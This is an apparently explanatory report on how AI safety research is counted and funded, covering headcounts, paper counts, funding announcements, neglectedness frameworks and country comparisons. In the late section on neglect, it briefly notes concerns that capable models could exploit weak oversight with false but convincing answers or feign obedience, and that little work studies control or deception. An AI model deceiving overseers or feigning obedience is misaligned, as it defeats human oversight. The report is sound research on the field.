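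The Navigation Fund, a foundation, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened and that the foundation's website no longer mentions it. A database built from announcements would still count the $20 million every year.

Public budgets change too. DSIT says that it may move money between years or programmes and that its spending may not match its plans. In the United States, Congress decides whether CAISI gets the $28 million in the President's request. A ministry comparing countries should use actual spending where figures are available. Where only plans exist, it should compare them with other plans for the same years, because comparing one country's spending with another's plans would favour whichever government announces larger sums.

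## Counts of researchers and organisations

The most recent full headcount, from September 2025, found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical research. It covers organisations known for working on safety, so it leaves out most of the people who write safety papers.

### Adding up staff lists

The usual method is to list every organisation that works on AI safety, estimate how many full-time-equivalent staff each has on it, and add up the estimates. Two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one full-time equivalent.

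*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) counts people trying to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. It excludes work on bias and self-driving cars, so its count is closer to the frontier safety definition than to the broad one. McAleese preferred organisations' own staff pages as sources, but also used information from employees, author lists in each organisation's publications, and LinkedIn.

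The 2022 count came to 277 technical researchers and 86 others, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. The largest entry was "Other", with 80 people, many of them independent researchers and students. McAleese found them by checking everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. An earlier version counted some people twice because several of the forum's leading authors worked at organisations already on the list.

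McAleese added up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation, then the highest, to get a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total. The true total would reach either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 200 to 375. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
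| Technical staff | 277 | 620 |
| Other staff, mostly in policy, governance and advocacy | 86 | 489 |
| Total | 363 | 1,109 |

The 2025 figures come from an update that lists 68 active technical organisations and 45 others. The total tripled in three years, but some of the increase comes from a longer list. Ten of the non-technical organisations, with 107 staff between them, existed by 2021 but aren't named in the 2022 count. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

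The published growth rates also depend on guesses about past staff numbers. McAleese's 2022 model has each organisation growing steadily from zero staff when it started, which gives growth of 28% a year in technical researchers. The 2025 model appears to use each organisation's current staff for every year since it started. That overstates early staff numbers and understates growth, giving a rate of 21% a year. The number of technical organisations grew 24% a year.

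Individual entries can be quite wrong. Apart Research appears twice in the 2025 technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is listed with 10 staff, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 staff in 2022 to 25 in 2025. A researcher there objected that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six people, worked on relevant topics.

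There doesn't seem to be a newer full count, but METR's growth gives a hint of what has happened since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has 31 technical staff in the 2025 list. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a Business Insider report, says METR had a team of 35 in August 2026. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. If other organisations have the same problem, the expected tripling of philanthropic funding in 2026 won't triple the number of researchers.

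### Who is missing from the lists

The 2025 list came from Google searches and an AI research tool, followed by visits to the organisations' websites. This method works well for nonprofits with "AI safety" on their home pages, but badly for professors who divide their time between alignment and other research, or for groups whose websites are in Chinese. Peking University, with one research group of 10 people, is the only Chinese institution among the 70 technical entries.

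The dataset of safety papers at three leading conferences gives some idea of how many people the lists miss. The share of its papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The number without a link rose from four to 804, so most of the growth clearly came from outside the tracked organisations.

The dataset's compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations. Including these would raise the 2026 share of linked papers only to about 17%. Some papers count as linked only because they received a grant from a safety funder, so the share with an author at a safety organisation is smaller.

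A headcount built from a list of such organisations therefore covers the employers behind perhaps a sixth of current conference papers on frontier safety. If people elsewhere wrote as many papers per person as the 620 technical staff at these organisations, the whole field would have about 3,900 technical staff. That is probably too high, because many listed organisations test models, train newcomers or write reports, and so publish few conference papers per employee. It is still consistent with a looser estimate of "several thousand" people working on major AI risks, including those at universities and large AI companies, which the reference website *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

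The lists also miss much of the field's growth. Their technical headcount roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while frontier safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Some researchers moved into safety without changing employer, so lists of safety organisations omit them.

Studies of the literature can have the same weakness. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They took the complete proceedings of two conferences for ethics. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. The near-equal totals don't measure the relative size of the two fields, because the number of safety papers depends on which labs and researchers they included.

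### Leech's case that academia contributes a lot

Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that early headcounts made safety look more neglected than it was, because they mainly covered people connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He argued that academia is so much larger that even a small useful fraction of its AI research could match the specialists' contribution.

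The calculation starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Some work directly on near-term safety, such as making today's systems robust. Others work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, in ways that also help with near-term safety. A part of all this near-term safety work should help control much more advanced AI later. So:

**relevant share = (capabilities share × overlap with near-term safety × useful part) + (near-term safety share × useful part)**

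Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work is worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

As an example with invented percentages, suppose that 90% of 90,000 academics work on capabilities and 3% on near-term safety. If 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with near-term safety, and 10% of near-term safety work is useful in the long run, the relevant share is 0.45% + 0.3%, or 0.75%. That is 675 academics, equivalent to 135 specialists after the discount. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, only 37 of whom were known to work on safety full-time.

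The result depends heavily on the share of near-term safety work that helps in the long run, since both terms are multiplied by it. If that share is only 1%, the result falls from 135 to about 14. Anyone who thinks that controlling very advanced AI is a separate problem, which today's research barely touches, would put the share near zero. Leech acknowledged this and described the individual estimates as low-confidence.

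Commenters disagreed mainly about the discount. One critic accepted that academia might contribute as much as Leech said, but thought it more likely that specialists did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, arguing that alignment needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. In the example above, if the specialists amounted to 100 full-time researchers, that share would require a discount of about 94%. The critic also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, and named two by specialists from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones that came to mind.

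Another objection was that nearly every problem gets indirect help. Thousands of academics study animals, for example, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Leech later summed up the post by saying "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Later conference data support Leech's prediction that academia would do more safety research over time. Companies wrote some of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026, but universities probably wrote most. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that academic institutions still produced the most AI preprints on arXiv between 2021 and 2025. The 804 papers also meet the frontier definition, so they are closer to the specialists' concerns than the adjacent research Leech had to count. How to weigh them against specialists' papers is still a matter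 of judgement.

### Which institutions and companies publish the most

Publication counts don't depend on whether an institution calls itself a safety organisation. The table lists the ten institutions with the most safety articles, according to ETO, and the number of technical staff in groups at each one, according to the 2025 headcount.

| Institution | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Listed technical staff, 2025 |
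|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 8 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 0 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 0 |
| MIT | 452 | 15 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 20 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 24 |
| Google (apparently; ETO's row has no name) | 363 | 30 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 0 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 0 |

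Half of these institutions have nobody on the headcount's technical list, partly because ETO's broad definition includes a lot of research that the headcount deliberately excludes. But it is hard to believe that nobody at Tsinghua or Microsoft works on the safety of advanced AI.

Safety research is also widely scattered. The ten institutions' articles add up to 4,424, or about 8% of the world total, and the real share is lower because a joint paper counts once for each institution. An analyst with exact staff numbers from all ten would still know very little about the researchers behind the remaining articles.

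The order changes somewhat when only the top-cited 10% of articles are counted. Tsinghua has the most (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon (126) and Google (119). About a third of Google's safety articles are top-cited, compared with a quarter of Tsinghua's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

ETO's top ten companies include Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Poor coverage of their work may be one reason. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that OpenAlex, one of ETO's main sources, contains no papers from Anthropic. For that study, both companies' research had to be collected from their websites.

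That study covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It uses fractional counting to divide credit between institutions. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The universities wrote more papers in total, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

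The overall share is less clear. The study describes 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439, or 12.5%, but its breakdown by sector gives 8,261 generative AI papers, exactly 1,178 fewer. Either the breakdown leaves out the safety papers, or the larger total includes them twice and the share is 14.3%. The companies are ahead of the universities in both cases.

A narrower count covers only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only one involved deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it, and none was about controlling a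 model that might be misaligned.

The count of 80 is almost certainly too low. Delaney and colleagues included papers linked from the companies' websites, along with arXiv papers that had certain keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. In the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post introducing the study, Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy said the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability output. Delaney acknowledged this limitation but declined to add the missing papers, because doing so for one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

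In the conference dataset, which covers more years, a paper counts towards a company's total if any author works there. Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers by this count, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. If each paper is instead assigned only to the organisation that led it, DeepMind's total falls to 42, behind MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers (48), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46). Mila ranks this high partly because the rules were more lenient for non-corporate organisations.

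### Company research that stays unpublished

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing would help competitors. Details of a defence can help people get around it. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found signs that AI companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

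Some of this work appears in system cards, which companies release with new models to describe how they tested them, and in risk reports, which set out why a company thinks a model is safe enough to use. Both can contain substantial research, such as attempts to find out whether a model deceives its testers. Paper counts usually miss them, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* explicitly excludes system cards. They also don't help with counting researchers, because a list of tests doesn't show how many people ran them.

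Outsiders have to guess how many technical safety staff each company employs. The 2025 headcount lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90. OpenAI's figure was 20 in 2022, but both numbers are so rough that the difference may not reflect a real decline.

New disclosure laws are unlikely to make safety researchers much easier to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law appears to require companies to disclose how many people work on safety.

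OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". Auditors may learn how many people a company has working on safety, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the figures will be published.

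A useful disclosure rule would require each company to report how many full-time equivalents work on safety, how many work on AI research overall, and how it defines safety. Without the definition, a company could count everyone who trains its chatbot to be polite as safety staff.

### Splitting the headcount by country

The 2025 list doesn't give locations, but the home countries of most of its technical organisations are well known. Assigning all of an organisation's staff to its home country gives a rough split by country.

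| Country | Technical staff, 2025 | Share of the headcount | Share of the world's safety articles (ETO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 350 | 56% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | About 140 | 23% | 4% |
| China | 10 | 2% | 12% |
| Elsewhere or unclear | About 120 | 19% | |

The British figure depends heavily on two employers, the government's AI Security Institute with 50 staff and Google DeepMind with 30. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in the United States and some of Anthropic's work in London, so the split between the two countries could be off by perhaps a few dozen people, which wouldn't change the order.

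The headcount's figure for China, ten people at Peking University, is too low to be useful. Concordia's list of Chinese frontier safety papers had reached 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, and ten people can't have written them all. The headcount gives the United States 35 times as many safety researchers as China, but ETO's figures give it less than twice as many safety articles. The headcount mostly reflects the location of organisations that describe themselves in English as working on AI safety.

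Even an accurate split wouldn't give each country's safety share, which also requires the number of AI researchers there. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) describes how to estimate the number of AI development jobs in the United States. That could provide a denominator for one country, although many people in those jobs build products and do no research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) finds the United States and China extending their lead in top AI talent, but it covers AI talent in general. Dividing the world's 620 technical staff by Leech's 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives 0.6% to 0.7%. This is only a rough indication, because the numerator is five years newer and includes many people outside universities.

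Counting the people who write safety papers would be a better way to compare countries. Each person could be weighted by the share of their AI papers that are about safety, so someone with two safety papers out of ten would count as a fifth of a researcher. This would include part-time academics and Chinese groups that are not on any list, and each person's affiliation would show which country to count them in. Software can do much of the sorting. Maganur and Kejriwal tested three language models on 100 records, and the models correctly identified whether a paper came from academia, industry or both 86% to 91% of the time. The method would still miss company staff who never publish, so it would undercount researchers in the United States and Britain more than in countries where universities do most of the work.

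## Whether the numbers show neglect

People usually quote a safety share to argue that the world neglects AI safety. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Safety makes up a small share of AI research.
2. The problem is important enough to deserve much more work.
3. Research has diminishing returns, so the less work a problem has received, the more the next researcher or dollar achieves.
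4. Extra money or attention would actually produce more useful safety research.

If all four premises hold, an extra researcher probably does more good in safety than elsewhere in AI. Counts of papers, patents, money and people are evidence only for premise 1.

### The framework behind the argument

The other premises come from a framework for choosing between causes that Coefficient Giving devised when it was called Open Philanthropy. The organization asks how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply (importance), whether a funder has clear ways to make progress on it (tractability), and how much attention others already give it (neglectedness). It prefers more neglected causes only if all else is equal.

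80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these three factors into an equation:

**good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)**

The three bracketed terms in the equation are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends on how much the world already spends on the problem, because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a big one. The equation doesn't include safety's share of AI research.

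80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale that drops two points for every tenfold increase in spending, from 6 points at $100 million a year to 4 at $1 billion. The main philanthropic funders' $566 million for AI safety in 2025 scores about 4.5, and the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 scores about 3.5. If importance and tractability stay the same, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third as much good as in 2025. That holds even if safety's share of AI spending falls.

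### Where the 1–3% figure comes from

The best-known use of a safety share is in a paper by about two dozen prominent authors, including Bengio and Hinton. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) said that humanity pours vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into safety, but gave no figure. *Science* published a revised version in 2024 that added an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety.

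For its range of 1% to 3%, the *Science* paper cites Toner and Acharya's study of citation clusters and ETO's Almanac page on AI safety, accessed in February 2024. Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Neither source appears to state the range. The clusters make up 0.8% of AI papers, and ETO's counts for 2017–2022 come to about 2.5%, which ETO reported as 2%. The range probably came from rounding 0.8% and 2.5% to whole numbers.

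If so, the lower end of the range covers three technical topics and the upper end covers the whole broad definition, so the range isn't a margin of error around one quantity. The range is also out of date, since ETO's newer data imply about 3% for 2019–2024, and the leading conferences have changed much more.

The paper counts also cover a broader problem than the one that most worries Bengio and colleagues, which is losing control of highly capable systems. In Toner and Acharya's clusters, 29% of the papers come from a single cluster that is almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. This work is still relevant, since Bengio and colleagues list robustness among the unsolved problems. But 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, or the result will be wrong. Combining a broad count of effort with the importance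 of a narrower problem makes the narrower problem look less neglected than it is.

### The call for one third

Bengio and colleagues also ask major tech companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use". This request was already in the 2023 version of their paper, so it can't have been a response to the 1–3% figure. They justify the fraction by the stakes rather than by a calculation, and describe the resulting funding as comparable to funding for capabilities.

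The 1–3% figure is a share of publications, while the one-third target is for budgets and includes ethical use as well as safety, so comparing them doesn't show that the world needs 10 to 30 times as much safety research. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, safety and ethics together made up 12.4% of papers in 2025. By that measure, the share would have to grow less than threefold to reach one third. Companies' budgets could be much further from the target than papers are, but companies don't publish the numbers needed to check.

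### A flat share with four times the papers

The amount of safety research can rise a lot even when its share of AI research stays steady, like ETO's 2%. If AI research grew from 100,000 to 400,000 papers a year and safety research grew from 2,000 to 8,000, the share would be 2% in both years.

Four times as many people now work on AI safety, so it is less neglected than before if the list of questions to answer has stayed the same. But if each new kind of AI system brings its own safety problems, the amount of work may have quadrupled too, leaving safety as neglected as it was.

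*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds the second assumption into an economic model of an AI company. In the model, the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power the company devotes to safety, not the amount. That may be reasonable for a company whose models keep getting more capable, but it is less reasonable for AI research worldwide, where roughly a tenth of papers are about medicine and few of those create new control problems.

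### What the next paper is worth

A low share describes the average effort so far, while a funder needs to know what the next paper will achieve. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces the same benefit. The value of one more paper is then:

**value of the next paper ≈ k ÷ number of papers so far**

Here *k* is how much good a given percentage increase in research on a topic does. Silva and Oduro counted two papers on control, meaning ways to contain a model that might try to cause harm, and 761 on interpretability. If *k* were the same for both topics, the next control paper would be worth about 380 times as much as the next interpretability paper. If *k* were 1,000 times larger for interpretability, interpretability would be the better choice despite being more crowded. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal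 impact* argues more generally that diminishing returns don't guarantee that extra work does more good in more neglected areas.

How much *k* varies therefore matters a great deal. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually differs between problems by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. Importance can differ by far more. A 380-fold difference in paper counts is a good reason to look closely at control, but it isn't conclusive.

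*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that some problems, such as getting friendly AI right, yield almost no benefit until someone solves them completely. The easy early steps on such a problem are worth almost nothing without the hard later ones, so a unit of work late in the project is worth as much as one at the start.

That is convincing if we know how much work is needed, but for AI safety nobody does. Suppose the solution will take somewhere between 1,000 and a million papers, and each tenfold range is equally likely. After 1,000 papers, the next 1,000 have about a 10% chance of completing the solution. After 100,000 papers without success, that chance is about 0.4%. This uncertainty brings back diminishing returns, even though a partial solution is worth nothing.

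In very small fields, returns may increase at first as more work is done. Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start before a period of fast progress. *A cause can be too neglected* points to set-up costs. A new topic such as control needs test environments, shared code and supervisors before most people can contribute, so its tenth paper may achieve more than its second. A funder who plans to support the topic for years should therefore count the later work that the early papers make possible.

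### What share would be right

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tries to divide its grants so that the next grant in each cause has a similar expected benefit. By that standard, the right share for safety is the one at which the next dollar does as much good in safety as in the rest of AI research.

With logarithmic returns, that share has a simple formula:

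**right share = value of doubling safety research ÷ (value of doubling safety research + value of doubling all other AI research)**

Anyone satisfied with a 3% share for safety has to believe that doubling safety research would do about one thirty-second as much good as doubling all other AI research. A share of one third is right if doubling safety research would do half as much good. The formula doesn't apply to people who think that more capability research does net harm, since they would want none of it.

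Someone who thinks safety is hard but solvable should want a larger share of AI research to address it than someone who thinks it is easy or impossible. Doubling the effort adds little if safety is easy, because a small effort already solves it, or if it is impossible.

Organisations also have to turn money into research, which is hard when they, like METR, can't find people to hire. In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If funding triples and the number of researchers stays the same, effective resources rise by only 73%. An extra dollar then adds 42% less, while an extra researcher adds 73% more. So a field can still be neglected for researchers even when it is crowded for donors.

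The reason for a low share also matters. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. A company that skips safety work because a competitor might overtake it has a bad reason, at least from everyone else's point of view, but a hospital research team that uses AI to read scans has a good reason not to study misaligned models.

### Is safety still neglected?

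Bengio and colleagues think AI safety research is badly neglected, and their best argument doesn't depend on a percentage. They think some safety problems are unlikely to disappear as models improve, because more capable systems are better at exploiting weak oversight, for example by producing false but convincing answers. Future systems might also learn to feign obedience, which they had seen only in theory when they wrote. Societies took decades to confront climate change, and there may be less time to deal with AI. On this view, researchers have to do the work before the danger is obvious, when they have the least reason to do it.

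Staffing at AI companies is some evidence of neglect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. These are percentages of all staff, so safety's share of research staff is probably higher.

Others accept that the volume of safety research has grown a lot but think it covers the wrong topics. Toner and Acharya suggested in 2022 that the prestige of work on adversarial examples might have drawn researchers away from related problems. The compilers of the three-conference dataset now recommend improving the quality and relevance of safety research over simply increasing the number of papers. Silva and Oduro, who come from a very different tradition, report the same pattern, writing that the catastrophic risks the field publicly uses to justify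 itself are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

This view relies on conference topics, which are an imperfect guide to how much research addresses safety. Many interpretability papers may bear on deception, and tests for dangerous capabilities often appear in company or government reports rather than in conference papers.

Silva and Oduro's main objection is that the frontier definition leaves out harms that AI is already causing. They argue that the field calls some harms catastrophes and others bias because of who gets hurt, not how severe the harm is. The definition has practical effects because companies' safety frameworks influence which tests people build and which research gets funded. Most of those frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

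Their most telling examples are papers on the field's own methods. Several found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented this as an ethical problem, but a reader who cares whether safety measures work would surely want them counted.

Including ethics nearly doubles the 2025 share, so protective research as a whole looks less neglected. But only 254 of the 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 (0.4%) focus on race, and only 77 name Black or African-diaspora communities. Someone who uses the wider definition to assess neglect also has to consider the people AI systems already harm when assessing importance.

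Ordinary AI research may already contribute a lot to AI safety. Gavin Leech argued this about academia in 2020, and commercial pressure strengthens the argument, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or invents facts. 80,000 Hours calls such contributions indirect effort and compares them to general biomedical research, which has probably produced most of the progress on ageing.

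Suppose the world publishes 3,000 safety papers and 100,000 other AI papers, and each of the others contributes 5% as much to safety as a safety paper does. The total effort then equals 8,000 safety papers, and doubling the number of safety papers raises that total by only 38%. Similarly, Gan finds that dedicating more of a company's computing power to safety adds relatively little when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power.

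The argument that models become safer as they become more capable, without separate safety research, is strong for reliability and weak for deliberate misuse or deception. In the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models scored better on human preferences but also contained more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The argument therefore has to be judged separately for each topic, which can't be done with a single worldwide percentage.

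The counts best fit the complaint that particular topics are neglected. A subject with more than 1,000 papers a year at leading conferences is hard to call ignored, though it may still get much less attention than it deserves. The case for neglect is much easier to make for control or dangerous-capability testing, where there is very little published work even by a generous count.

### One year under three definitions

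The table applies three definitions to the 20,160 papers that the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's data accepted in 2025. Safety and ethics together approximate the broad definition, except that they include most privacy research and leave out reliability papers.

| What counts | Papers in 2025 | Share | Increase needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics (roughly the broad definition) | 2,495 | 12.4% | 2.7 times |
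| Frontier safety | 1,282 | 6.4% | 5.2 times |
| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biorisk | 28 at most | 0.14% at most | At least 240 times |

The figure of 28 is the total for 2020 to 2025, so the number for 2025 alone can't be higher. Adding every paper on monitoring models or on deliberately building misaligned ones to study them raises the total only to 49, or 0.24%.

An official responsible for fair and reliable AI could see an established field in the first row, while someone concerned about loss of control could see almost nothing in the last row, even though both rows cover the same conferences in the same year. The last column is only for comparing the rows, because Bengio and colleagues didn't ask for a third of all papers, let alone a third on four topics.

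### Neglect or specialisation in a single country

A country with a low safety share may simply specialise in other parts of AI. Countries can use each other's published results, so a Japanese company can use an American method for detecting deceptive models the day it is published. If the world has enough safety research, it doesn't matter much which countries produce it, and countries may do better by specialising.

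Comparing safety with other subjects helps to show whether a country avoids safety in particular. The table gives specialisation indices for 2019–2024, calculated from ETO's country shares for safety, medicine and autonomy (which includes self-driving technology). An index of 1 means average focus.

| | Safety | AI in medicine | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| China | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

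China is below average in all three subjects, and its index for medicine is almost as low as its index for safety. Few people would conclude that China neglects medical AI. Its researchers may concentrate on other subjects, or ETO's records may miss more Chinese papers in these three. Either way, an index of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a specific lack of interest in safety than it seems. The index for safety is still the lowest of the three, so some neglect is possible.

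Countries can also specialise within safety. Toner and Acharya found that China's output grew quickly in robustness but lagged far behind America's in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. These places would rank differently in a count of one topic than in a count of the whole field.

Because results move freely between countries, each country also has a reason to leave the work to others. A country with 2% of the world's AI users pays the full cost of a safety paper and gets perhaps 2% of the benefit. A low share can then look sensible to each government while the world as a whole does too little. This is one of the bad reasons for neglect, and it is a problem for governments to solve together, since it can't be seen in any single country's share.

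Some safety research doesn't transfer well between countries, so a country can neglect it even when others publish a lot. Language is the clearest example. If safety methods developed for standard American English fail speakers of African American English, a government has little reason to assume those methods work in Tamil or Hausa. Someone has to test models in those languages, and foreign researchers may never do it.

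Laws also create local needs. The European Union's privacy law includes provisions on a person's right to an explanation of how their data has been processed. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prospect of having to give these explanations may have encouraged European research on interpretability. The resulting methods are useful anywhere, but only people who know European law can judge whether a particular explanation satisfies it.

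A government also needs to be able to test AI systems itself. Before a ministry lets a system handle benefit claims, it needs staff who can examine the system, computing power to run the tests, and access to the model. A foreign paper can explain how to do the testing but can't provide any of these. A country's safety share is a poor measure of its ability to do this testing. The United Kingdom's share of 3.2% is close to the world average and below America's 4.5%, yet its AI Security Institute has about seven times the budget of its American counterpart.
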